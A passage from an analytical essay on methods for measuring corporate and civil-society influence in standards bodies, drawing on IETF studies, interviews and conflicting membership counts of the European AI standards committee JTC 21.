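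With both measures and a full set of controls included, the effect of hiding a chair's name fell to almost zero, while the effect of hiding an author's publication record remained. Readers may therefore have been responding more to a record of good work than to the position of chair. But a name can also suggest political weight, and the experiment cannot separate that from a record of good work.

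Another possible objection is that staff were more likely to hide the names of chairs who had done little of the writing, because "et al." usually replaces names late in a list. Simcoe and Waguespack checked this by allowing for the chair's place in the list and also by leaving out drafts with a chair as first author. The results were similar, though less precise.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,326 drafts that working groups had taken on as their own, 47% of which became RFCs. Hiding a chair's name made almost no difference to these drafts. Without controls, however, drafts with a chair among their authors did much better than others. Someone who saw only that correlation could easily have concluded that chairs' names were winning support for their drafts.

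The finding applies only in a limited way to the content of standards, because names did not matter for working-group drafts, the only drafts that can become formal IETF standards. Names mattered earlier, when people were deciding which unsolicited ideas to look at. In a safety committee, an unknown consumer group would therefore be at a disadvantage when proposing a new topic, but less so when commenting on a draft that everyone has to read.

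Favouring known authors might also be a sensible way to find good drafts. To test this, Simcoe and Waguespack compared citations to RFCs published by chairs and by other authors. If the IETF had lower standards for chairs, more of their weak drafts would be published, and their RFCs should be cited less. Chairs' RFCs received more citations from other RFCs and about as many from patents. The results for academic articles were inconclusive. The researchers tentatively conclude that names were a useful guide to quality. But citations from other RFCs may reflect the same deference to well-known people, and the test doesn't cover good drafts by unknown authors that expired unread.

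Some IETF participants seem to believe that adding authors' names to a draft helps it. The IESG (2021), the steering group to which the area directors belong, reported complaints from people who were surprised to find themselves listed as authors, including some who had never seen the draft. The IESG thought that some authors were adding names to suggest support and gain acceptance. If this is common, it also creates false ties in co-author networks.

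### Commercial stakes and delay

A participant who cannot get a preferred clause adopted may still be able to delay other participants' clauses. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examined whether commercial interests slowed the IETF between 1993 and 2003. Over roughly that period, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% to more than 80%.

Simcoe starts with a bargaining model. Each of $k+1$ committee members sponsors a design, and only one design can become the standard. In each round, the member with the best design, of quality $x$, can offer every other member a concession that costs $b$. The others accept if

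$$\pi(x,0) + \gamma b \geq \beta V$$

Here $\pi(x,0)$ is what a member gains when somebody else's design wins, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the concession's cost that reaches the recipient as a benefit. $V$ is the value of going on to another round, and $\beta$ reduces it because the round comes later. The proposer has to come out ahead too, so

$$\pi(x,1) - kb \geq \beta V$$

where $\pi(x,1)$ is the gain from having one's own design chosen. If winning is worth much more than losing, members have a reason to hold out for another round. If $\gamma$ is low, buying their agreement is expensive. The committee then takes longer than would be best for its members as a group. Some delay is useful even in this model, because designs improve from one round to the next.

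To test the model, Simcoe measured what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a working group's list that belonged to commercial organisations in the year before a draft appeared. Because a commercial group might be slow for other reasons, such as difficult technology or a disorganised chair, he compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment without endorsing them as standards. These nonstandards go through the same process, often in the same group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them.

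On average, standards took 774 days and nonstandards 595. As a group's commercial share rose, the gap widened.

| Comparison | Extra days for a standard per percentage point of commercial share | Extra days for a rise of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only standards and nonstandards with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
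| Allowing for drafts that changed track | 12.3 | 369 |

The commercial share of participants in the IETF's working groups grew by about 30 percentage points in the 1990s. For an increase of that size, Simcoe's main estimate implies that commercialisation added about eight months to the time a typical standard took. The estimate from within working groups still implies more than five months, and it is perhaps the most cautious because it removes any lasting differences between groups.

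As the model predicts, the effect was larger for applications, where companies were launching new products, than for basic routing, where the main protocols already existed. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, relative to nonstandards, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise because they could not trade patent licences or support on another standard. But within working groups, this difference fell to about three months and was not statistically significant.

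The design depends on nonstandards being a fair comparison. A draft that meets fierce opposition can end up as a nonstandard, as one naming protocol did after 48 revisions as a proposed standard. Simcoe tried to correct for such switches by checking whether the first version contained words such as "MUST" and "SHALL", which usually signal an intended standard. This correction produced the highest estimate in the table. Even with it, technical difficulty would be counted as conflict if commercial groups took on harder technical problems in their standards but not in their nonstandards.

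Simcoe measured the effect of commercial participation as a whole, so the result cannot show that any particular company caused a delay or changed a clause. The effect may also differ in size for safety rules, because the model assumes that every member benefits from a good standard, even if someone else's design wins. The European AI standards are also late, but that alone is not evidence that companies are holding out, because the Commission's objections to the drafts also created work.

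### Tracing wording through drafts

Publication as an RFC is a crude measure of a draft's success, because a group can rewrite most of a draft before publishing it. Text tracing is more precise. The analyst collects every submission and every successive draft, then checks whose wording appears in the next version.

One way is to break the texts into short runs of words. Let $P$ be the set of runs in a submission, $D_0$ the set in the draft at the time, and $D_1$ the set in the next draft. The share of the submission's new wording that survives is

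$$\frac{|(P \setminus D_0) \cap D_1|}{|P \setminus D_0|}$$

The analyst ignores any of the participant's text that was already in the old draft and counts how much of the rest appears in the new one.

Suppose the current draft reads "Providers shall keep records of serious incidents for five years", and the next version reads "Providers shall keep records of serious incidents for one year where practicable". Between the two versions, the committee received one submission from a company and one from a privacy regulator. The results below use runs of three words.

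| Submission | New runs | Runs that survive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: "Providers shall keep records of serious incidents for one year" | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Regulator: "Providers shall retain records of serious incidents for twelve months" | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The company gets all the credit, although the regulator asked for the same period. The committee might have made the change on the regulator's request alone. Neither submission contains the words "where practicable", which may weaken the clause more than the shorter period does. They could have come from the editor or from a remark in a meeting.

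Matching by meaning would fix the regulator's score. An analyst could give a language model the old draft, the submission and the new draft, and have it list each requested change and whether the committee adopted it in full, in part or not at all. Xu's 2025 thesis used GPT-4o for the simpler task of helping to grade the importance of change requests. Tracing requested changes would need a similar check against human judgements. The analyst should also remove company names before running the model, because a model trained on public text may associate certain companies with leading the field and could be more likely to count their requests as adopted in unclear cases.

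Better matching would not show who caused the change. Both submissions might borrow from a text the committee was going to follow anyway, such as an existing international standard. An experienced participant may also submit wording the group has already agreed on informally. The analyst needs to trace deletions as well as additions, since a company that wants a duty removed succeeds when the wording is deleted.

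Text tracing is therefore most useful for measuring outcomes within a natural experiment. Simcoe and Waguespack could have compared how much of the original wording survived in drafts where a chair's name was hidden and in drafts where it was visible. That would have shown whether well-known authors also keep more control over their text once a group takes it up.

AI writing tools make shared wording a less reliable clue to influence. If two participants polish their submissions with the same language model, their phrasing may be similar even if neither has read the other's work. *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes IETF rules on the use of AI in preparing documents and on crediting authors, editors and contributors. If authors disclosed their use of AI, analysts could at least treat those documents separately.

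### Signs of influence in emails

Khare, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Linguistic Markers of Influence in a Large Online Organisation*, found that they could predict how influential IETF participants were from the text of their emails. They analysed the emails with BERT, an early language model, and LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as pronouns and emotions. More influential participants tended to use more words in the "we" category.

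The researchers also compared emails the same people wrote before and after they became influential, and found that their language differed. Comparing people with themselves is more informative than comparing different people, because a person's native language and general writing habits mostly stay the same.

But the differences probably result from influence more than they create it. A person who becomes a chair will write "we seem to have consensus" because the job requires it. Saying "we" more often would not give an ordinary participant a chair's power. Researchers could use the method to find people who act as leaders without holding office, then study them by tracing texts or conducting interviews. The method would need to be tested again on any AI committee, because many participants write in a second language and may use software to edit their emails.

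### Repeating the tests for AI standards

Researchers could try most of these designs on AI-related work at the IETF, and some of them at W3C and NIST. At SC 42 and JTC 21, they would run into missing records.

| Design | Records it needs | What outsiders lack at SC 42 and JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden names | Successful and failed proposals, with some names hidden by accident or by design | The proposals and what happened to them |
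| Merger of industry groups | Members of each group, and proposals by company | Experts' employers and their proposals |
| Choice of projects | Who supported each project and who could have done | The companies behind national nominations |
| Delay | Dates of standards and of comparable documents, and who took part | Experts' employers |
| Text tracing | Submissions and successive drafts | Submissions and working drafts |
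| Language of emails | Messages by the same people over several years | The messages |

NIST may be the easiest place to start tracing text, because an analyst can usually check which public comments led to changes in the final version. The results would show whose comments persuaded officials, not who won an argument in a committee. At JTC 21, outsiders can compare an enquiry draft with the published standard to see which sentences changed, but they can't tell who asked for the changes.

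The delay study comes closest to being feasible at SC 42, because the stages of SC 42's projects are public. SC 42 also publishes technical reports, which give information without setting requirements and could serve as the equivalent of Simcoe's nonstandards. Data on the share of experts who work for companies are missing. Even with those data, there would be few groups to compare, because SC 42 has only a small fraction of the 249 working groups in Simcoe's data.

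Small samples would be a problem for the other designs too. An AI committee may produce only a few dozen standards, but it can receive hundreds of comments on each draft, so researchers would do better to study individual comments than whole standards.

At CEN and CENELEC, a draft can skip the formal vote only if it did well at enquiry. National bodies should have less power over these drafts than over those that still face a vote, but comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of that power, because the groups would differ from the start. A fairer comparison would be between drafts that narrowly passed the enquiry and drafts that narrowly failed, though there may never be enough of either.

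A committee could run an experiment rather than wait for one to happen by accident. Its secretariat could hide the sponsor's name on a random half of written comments when it first circulates them, then reveal the names before the group decides. If comments from large companies were adopted more often only when the companies' names were visible, the names must have helped. The secretariat could match comments to sponsors itself and publish only the totals, which would keep individual experts' employers confidential.

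## Interviews, surveys and observation inside committees

When a committee keeps its drafts and minutes closed, researchers can still question participants or observe meetings. They may also learn things that even complete records would leave out. For example, policymakers told Hennessy and Mügge that a lot of negotiation over the AI standards took place before the Commission issued its formal request. The published request records the outcome of that negotiation but not who made concessions.

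Organisations that represent consumers and workers can appeal against decisions at CEN and CENELEC, but a low number of appeals in the records does not necessarily mean that these organisations are content with the decisions. In *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC said that appeals take so much work that ANEC files fewer than it otherwise would.

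Interviews can also help identify consultants' clients. *Who Develops ISO Standards?* (Morikawa and Morrison, 2004) found, by counting, that corporations were under-represented in one large ISO committee compared with the "standards industry", people such as consultants and certifiers whose business is standards. A consultant's longtime colleagues may know who the clients are.

### Fifty interviews about AI standards

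Many standards bodies publish very little about who proposed or drafted a standard. Partly for this reason, Roberts and Ziosi relied on interviews in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 study involving the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They spoke to 50 experts about whether international standards could help govern advanced AI, using fairness in large language models as their test case.

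Roberts and Ziosi used maximum variation sampling, deliberately choosing people with different roles and interests. They included people who write standards at the traditional bodies, people at competing organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who would use the standards. One interviewee explained that this mattered because some people who write standards see every problem as "a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

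A claim is more credible when people with opposing interests agree on it. But a sample chosen for variety cannot show how common an opinion is among all participants. Roberts and Ziosi also usually attribute findings to "some" or "multiple" interviewees, so readers cannot tell how many people made a point.

One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on, and SC 42 had 45 participating countries at the time. But interviewees said that civil society, smaller companies and the Global South were under-represented. Richer countries sent much larger delegations and spoke more. Members from the Global South often abstained because they had taken less part in the work, a reason that a voting record would not show.

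Several interviewees said certain large technology companies had significant influence. Some described companies placing experts on several national committees, where they can affect several countries' votes. However, interviewees said OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. These companies had no tradition of writing formal standards and preferred faster-moving forums. An analyst who put all large AI companies in one category would miss this difference.

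### Time, money and access

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. The 80-hour figure may not be meant literally, since it amounts to more than 11 hours a day, seven days a week.

Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents the trade union confederation ETUC in JTC 21, estimated in an interview with Galvagna that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month, with the most work when the committee resolves comments. Standards generally take two to five years to develop, and those in new fields such as AI take closer to five. One standard could therefore require 48 to 600 hours. At the busiest stage, someone with five hours a week could follow about two standards. By Hennessy and Mügge's count, JTC 21 had 40 published or under way in November 2025.

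Civil society representatives told Galvagna that they had to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. Some of ANEC's national counterparts missed meetings and lost their good standing under their national body's rules, after which the committee disregarded their contributions. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is longer than a one-year grant would cover.

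Companies can treat these costs as an investment, because a favourable standard helps them sell their products. Consumer groups and trade unions have nothing to sell, as *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) points out. The report, led by the environmental coalition ECOS for an EU expert group on standardisation, lists working hours and travel to meetings around the world among the costs, but gives no amounts.

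Access is harder at the international level than at the European one. The four EU-funded organisations for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment can join any CEN or CENELEC committee by right. To send their own experts to ISO or IEC, they have to apply separately to each committee, whose national members vote on the application. Committees have no deadline for dealing with applications, so an applicant can miss the stage at which comments matter. Some ISO and IEC committees have rejected applications from ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards.

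These refusals can affect European law, because about 40% of the harmonised standards cited in support of EU legislation are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC publications. When a text goes to consultation at the European and international levels in parallel, the European organisations can comment on it but cannot attend the ISO or IEC meetings that decide what to do with the comments.

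The expert group's members included organisations that would gain from easier access, but also CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which had less reason to exaggerate the obstacles. The group reported that 57% of national standards bodies in Europe permanently include representatives of small firms and societal groups in their governing or advisory structures, while 27% have no such measures. It could not compile figures for the technical committees, where experts write the standards.

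Other civil society groups have even fewer ways to take part. A group needs members in at least four countries to become a partner organisation of JTC 21. When Galvagna polled a workshop for groups with relevant expertise, fewer than a quarter of respondents said they qualified, and none met the conditions for EU-funded status. But these results come from at most 12 of the 25 people who attended.

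### How much of a contribution survives

Saint-Aubin told Galvagna that ETUC's suggestions on a 60-page standard ended up in a single footnote. Giovannini said that six years of work by ANEC on another standard changed one line. These accounts are weaker evidence of exclusion than they seem, because David Filip, who works for Huawei and convenes an SC 42 working group, said that even industry experts are lucky if their contributions appear in one to three lines of the final text. A fair comparison would need to account for how many changes each side requested and how much those changes mattered.

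Counting lines can also understate a participant's effect on the agenda. Filip said Saint-Aubin helped shape his group's plan of future work and drew attention to decent working conditions when others focused mainly on industry and innovation. Ansgar Koene, who chaired an IEEE group on algorithmic bias, said the idea for annexes on cultural differences and national laws came from people without computer science backgrounds.

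Giovannini describes a standard on lifts whose drafters came mainly from five large manufacturers. They chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission then declined to cite the standard because it did not meet accessibility requirements. This account is specific enough for researchers to check against the published text and the Commission's decision.

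### Value judgements and speed

Some topics never produce a proposal to count because the committee avoids them. Experts at standards bodies are supposed to settle disagreements on technical grounds, but many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that this was possible for fairness. One said that a system following the US four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK. Under that rule, a selection process may be discriminatory if a protected group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Other interviewees thought that standards could still offer useful guidance if they did not prescribe an ethical position.

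Koene told Galvagna that JTC 21's experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define them. The experts planned to write procedures and documentation requirements instead of thresholds. James Davenport, a professor who represents the British standards body in JTC 21, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The law does not specify whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among applicants, but a program has to do one or the other.

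Those interviews took place in spring 2022, when JTC 21 had just started work. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, fits their prediction because it covers how a provider organises itself, but one standard is weak evidence, especially when it is about management.

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, which their interviewees considered too slow for many problems with language models. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that reduced scrutiny can make it easier for companies to capture the result. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because some newcomers could not attend regularly and reopened questions that were nearly settled. Filip also thought that inclusion took extra time, but considered it worthwhile.

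Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should standardise well-established practices and work with more agile organisations on detailed technical tests. This might produce better tests, but it would move some important choices away from bodies with formal rules on participation.

### What a survey of companies adds

Interviews can uncover an obstacle, but a survey is better for finding out how many organisations face it. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) reports the first large survey of its kind. The researchers collected nearly 1,400 questionnaires from companies between September 2001 and May 2002. They chose companies at random within each industry, giving those with more employees a higher chance, and about 32% responded. The questionnaire had 36 questions, and the researchers also used 66 interviews with standards experts.

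In one survey question, Mattli and Büthe asked companies how often they tried to get involved when a new international standard was under discussion. Larger companies tried more often, but this difference disappeared after controlling for other factors. The researchers found this surprising because anecdotes usually describe large companies as dominant. However, the result covers only attempts to take part, so large companies could still be more successful when they do take part. Size may also affect involvement through the factors they controlled for. For instance, if large companies can more easily afford to take part, controlling for cost would hide some of their advantage.

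Büthe and Mattli later expanded the research to more than 2,000 companies and over 200 interviews, as they explain in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). They compared ISO and IEC with the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for companies' financial reports. They found that companies had more influence when their national institutions told them about new projects early and helped them present a shared position.

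European institutions did this well for product standards and American institutions did it well for accounting. Each side's interests tended to win in the field where its institutions did well. This is good evidence that a country's economic power alone does not determine the outcome, though the two fields also differ in other ways.

Early information matters because the first stage sets a standard's scope. Büthe and Witte (2004), in *Product Standards in Transatlantic Trade and Investment*, call this probably the most decisive step. Each later stage builds on what the group has already agreed, so latecomers have to reopen settled questions. Public comment periods help little if people have not heard about the draft or cannot follow its technical details, which committees usually present without giving reasons for them.

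The rankings in this research may be out of date. The University of Oxford's *Demystifying Private Sector Standards Bodies* reports Büthe and Mattli's finding that China was frequently under-represented, but Barrett found that China now takes part in more ISO committees than any major Western country. The advantage of hearing about a standard early is less likely to have changed, because committees still build each draft on the last one.

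### Informal barriers in an open body

Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, so formal access rules cannot explain why some people have little effect there. In *Changing Minds and Machines*, Cath-Speth (2021) studied this question through ethnography, which involves spending a long time with a group to learn how it works. Between 2017 and 2020, Cath-Speth followed human rights advocates who wanted IETF engineers to consider how protocols affect people's rights. The study also draws on archives and 65 interviews.

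Cath-Speth found that the IETF's working practices excluded people and that its culture made it harder for advocates to apply human rights norms. Engineers tended to reject political questions about their work and intervened in public-interest matters mainly when their own commitments to liberty and autonomy were under threat. Cath-Speth calls this "engineered innocence". In slides for a 2021 meeting of internet network operators, the same researcher (cited as Cath, 2021) attributed the problem to a "conflation of procedural openness with cultural accessibility".

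The IETF's attendance records therefore cannot show how open it is in practice. They include people who came once and never returned, but not their reasons for leaving, and they omit people who heard about the culture and stayed away. Simcoe and Waguespack's study of hidden names offers some independent support for informal barriers. They found that a well-known author's name helped an unsolicited draft at the IETF, even though anyone could submit one.

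However, some of the resistance may have been disagreement about engineering. *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force*, an analysis of emails about the same debate, describes a concern that adding human rights considerations could jeopardise interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. An engineer could share that concern and still welcome people who disagreed. To separate exclusion from disagreement, a researcher could compare how the group treats newcomers who bring human rights proposals with how it treats newcomers who bring ordinary technical ones.

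Cath-Speth was also close to the people in the study, having belonged to a public-interest technology group and worked for Niels ten Oever, a prominent human rights advocate at the IETF. Such ties help a researcher understand what people mean and get them to talk openly, but they can make one side's account seem more natural.

### Who agrees to talk

Interviews can overstate dissatisfaction within a committee if dissatisfied members are more willing to take part. Suppose 30 of a committee's 100 members are dissatisfied, and 40% of them agree to an interview but only 10% of the others do. The researcher then speaks to 12 dissatisfied members and seven satisfied ones, so about 63% of interviewees are dissatisfied, compared with 30% of the committee. Interviews can also understate dissatisfaction if unhappy members have already left or fear offending colleagues.

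| Study | Evidence | How the researchers found people |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Ziosi | 50 interviews | Chose people with varied roles |
| Galvagna | 7 interviews and a 25-person workshop | Public profiles, referrals, existing contacts and invitations |
| Hennessy and Mügge | 10 interviews | Mostly whoever was available and willing |
| Mattli and Büthe | Nearly 1,400 questionnaires and 66 interviews | Random sample of companies for the questionnaire |
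| Cath-Speth | 65 interviews and three years of fieldwork | Long-term contact with IETF participants |

Galvagna's study is especially vulnerable to this problem because JTC 21 does not publish its experts' names, and most of those Galvagna could identify declined to take part. In the report, Galvagna also discloses belonging to an ETUC taskforce on AI and having once applied unsuccessfully for CEN-CENELEC partner status on behalf of a student-led organisation. The same doubt about who responds applies to the interviews and questionnaire that campaigners used to study JTC 21's make-up.

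Random sampling does not remove the problem if many people ignore the survey. With a 32% response rate, if half of respondents gave an answer, it could be true of anywhere between 16% and 84% of the companies contacted. The real figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but we cannot rule out either one from the replies alone.

Anonymity may encourage people to speak freely, but it prevents others from checking what they said. Galvagna named all seven interviewees, so readers can take into account that Filip works for Huawei or that Saint-Aubin represents trade unions. Hennessy and Mügge's interviewees would speak freely only off the record. The researchers compared what they heard with documents wherever possible, but they acknowledge that others cannot fully corroborate the findings.

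### Comparing interviews with records

Interviews and records both suggest that consumers have little presence in international standards work. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described civil society as under-represented, and the EU expert group cites an internal ISO assessment from 2024 in which consumer interests made up less than 1% of recorded participants in technical bodies. The ISO figure covers every subject, so the share in SC 42 could differ. But the two sources are independent, and ISO has little reason to understate its own inclusiveness.

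Accounts of the European Commission's role differ. The Commission has no vote in JTC 21 or SC 42, and it says its officials do not take part in drafting at JTC 21. Yet two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had intervened in both committees when working-group texts conflicted with the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge treated this cautiously because they had few sources, and listed such involvement as "not observed" in their summary of the evidence.

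Both accounts could be accurate. An official who warns that the Commission will not accept a clause drafts nothing, but the group may rewrite the clause the next day in response. The Commission's documented objections to JTC 21's drafts make the interviewees' account plausible for that committee, while the evidence for SC 42 is thinner. To test the interviewees' account, a researcher would need to ask which clause an official objected to and when, then compare the drafts from before and after that date.

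## Two conflicting counts of the European AI committee

Two counts of JTC 21's experts, begun about three months apart, seem to give opposite answers about who supplies most of them. Campaigners found that more than half of the members they could identify worked for companies or consultancies. According to the European Commission's summary of the committee's own questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

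### Members found through LinkedIn

The campaigners' count comes from *Bias baked in*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published in January 2025. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had a stake in the result, but it explained its method in enough detail for others to judge the count.

JTC 21's secretariat did not respond to a request for a list of participants. The researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved. They found a few more names on speaker profiles and similar pages, for a total of 143 people.

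| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| No published breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for US corporations, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

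The headcount alone does not support the study's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*. Nearly a quarter of 54 is about 13 people, or 9% of everyone on the list, and adding Huawei brings the figure to about 12%. The count is evidence that industry as a whole has a majority, but the claim that a few technology giants dominate depends on the interviews and on who holds which posts.

Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate. It also saw no reason to assume that some people were more likely than others to report their membership, which seems too optimistic. Consultants may win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while civil servants gain little by mentioning one, so the search could have overrepresented consultants. It could also have missed employees of companies that prefer discretion.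 The published figures do not show which error is larger.

### National committees

Countries vote on JTC 21's drafts, so the make-up of their national mirror committees also matters. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of three committees that publish their membership.

| Country | Listed members | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
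| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

These counts are more reliable than the LinkedIn search because they start from membership information published by the national bodies. But CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members, and the few that publish this information may not be typical.

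People can also hold a seat on a mirror committee without contributing to the standards. An officer in one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people keep track of the work in practice and at most five write the standards.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position, but may have some choice in how to present it. One JTC 21 expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

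Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university had hosted the meeting after Dublin. Hosting gives a company visibility, but nobody has shown that it changed a draft.

Consumer groups and trade unions have no comparable route to a vote. The four EU-funded organisations on the committee can submit a formal opinion, which voters see while the ballot is open, but it does not count towards the result. In a presentation in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), ETUC describes this right as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and reports using it very little. To affect the vote, ETUC would have to work through the national bodies, but it has only about 14 to 17 active experts across all the subjects it follows, too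 few to put one in each of the 34 countries.

### Editors and convenors at SC 42

JTC 21 takes much of its material from SC 42. The June issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists 11 documents on AI that CEN and CENELEC had published by May 2025, eight of which were adoptions of ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found from a progress chart published by JTC 21's chair that more than a third of the standards the committee was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC standards.

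The chart listed an editor for seven of the ISO/IEC standards. Six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, whose convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft.

Editors choose much of a standard's wording, so this is a stronger sign of opportunity to influence the standard than the number of seats. But seven is a small sample, and the study does not compare any editor's text with what the group had decided. Someone's employer is also weak evidence of how they run a group. David Filip, the Huawei employee who told Galvagna that including more people was worth the extra time, was also an SC 42 convenor.

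### Coordination between experts

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. Several said that large companies placed people in more than one national delegation. One expert recalled people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until it turned out they had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

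Speakers at JTC 21 meetings give their name and country but not their employer, so a newcomer could easily mistake one company's position for broad agreement. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also described companies with experts on several national committees. Most interviewees' names are confidential in both studies, so some people may have been interviewed for both, but the practice is at least well known among insiders.

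Companies can also influence a standard without a majority. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, said that a project often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Civil society groups rarely have such a text ready. One expert from a non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents.

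Most of these accounts come from critics of industry's role or from people who would not give their names. A list of employers would make it simple to check the claim about a shared line manager, but JTC 21 does not publish one.

### The committee's own questionnaire

ETUC and Small Business Standards initiated JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, and an ETUC representative chairs it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), the task group's plans included indicators that working groups could use to monitor their own progress.

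On 14 March 2025, the task group sent a questionnaire about the experts in JTC 21's working groups. It asked about their country, gender, experience, the interest they represented, how much time they spent on the work and how well they knew the AI Act. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

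That sentence is almost all that is public about the answers. The full results are on the committee's platform, behind a login. ETUC promised in its September 2025 issue to publish a synthesis in the next one, but the November issue contained none. The December issue listed the topics and mentioned that the task group had presented the outcomes to the plenary, again without figures. The public accounts do not give a response rate, the share of any single group or a definition of "independent".

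The questionnaire's organisers had little reason to exaggerate civil society's share, since trade unions and consumer groups have long complained of being outnumbered. The Commission had more reason to choose a favourable summary, because it was answering a complaint that industry dominated the committee. The Commission also added four groups together, which hides how each compares with companies. If companies supplied 40% of the experts and none of the four groups supplied more than 20%, the Commission's sentence would still be true even though companies were by far the largest group.

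The Commission had earlier given a different impression. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, officials acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". They had no official figures at the time, so they may have been guessing or have accepted the campaigners' numbers. The committee's membership could also have changed before the questionnaire went out, but it is unlikely to have changed much in two months.

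### How both counts could be right

How each count classifies consultants could explain the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies because companies are often their clients. A self-employed consultant answering a questionnaire might well choose "independent".

The table below applies both approaches to the campaigners' data. Because the study does not break down the last 29 people, the table shows the results with and without them.

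| Consultants count as | People included | Industry | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | All 143 | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Independents | All 143 | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |
| Industry | 114 with a published group | 78 (68%) | 36 (32%) |
| Independents | 114 with a published group | 54 (47%) | 60 (53%) |

Industry has a majority only in the two rows that include consultants. If just seven of the 24 consultants were counted as independents, industry would have 71 of the 143 people, just under half.

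Classifying small firms raises a similar problem. ETUC's report on the November 2025 plenary listed Small Business Standards as part of civil society, though that group represents businesses. If the questionnaire used the same classification, some people whom the campaigners would call industry were counted as civil society. In their 2004 study of ISO, Morikawa and Morrison avoided part of this problem by putting consultants and certifiers in a separate category.

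The counts could also cover different people. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in January 2025, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57. Let $N$ be the number of experts, and suppose that the campaigners classified everyone they found correctly. Industry's true share $s$ must then satisfy

$$\frac{78}{N} \leq s \leq \frac{N-65}{N}$$

The lower limit assumes that none of the experts the search missed were from industry, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were. The range is 39% to 68% with 200 experts and 26% to 78% with 300.

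The true share is unlikely to be near either limit, but a much smaller error could eliminate industry's majority. If the committee had 300 experts, the search would have missed 157. If 45% of those missed were from industry, compared with 55% of those found, industry's overall share would be just below half.

The questionnaire has the same weakness, because some experts probably did not answer it. Suppose that 165 of 300 experts are from industry, and that 40% of them reply, compared with 60% of the other 135. The task group would receive 66 replies from industry and 81 from the others, who would make up 55% of the respondents but only 45% of the committee. Response rates could plausibly differ in this way, since a questionnaire about inclusiveness probably appeals most to people who feel left out.

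These calculations show that the two counts can be compatible, but not how the task group coded consultants, how many people replied or which count is closer to the truth. The task group could answer most of these questions by publishing one table giving the number of experts invited, the number who replied and a separate row for consultants. These totals would not reveal any individual's employer.

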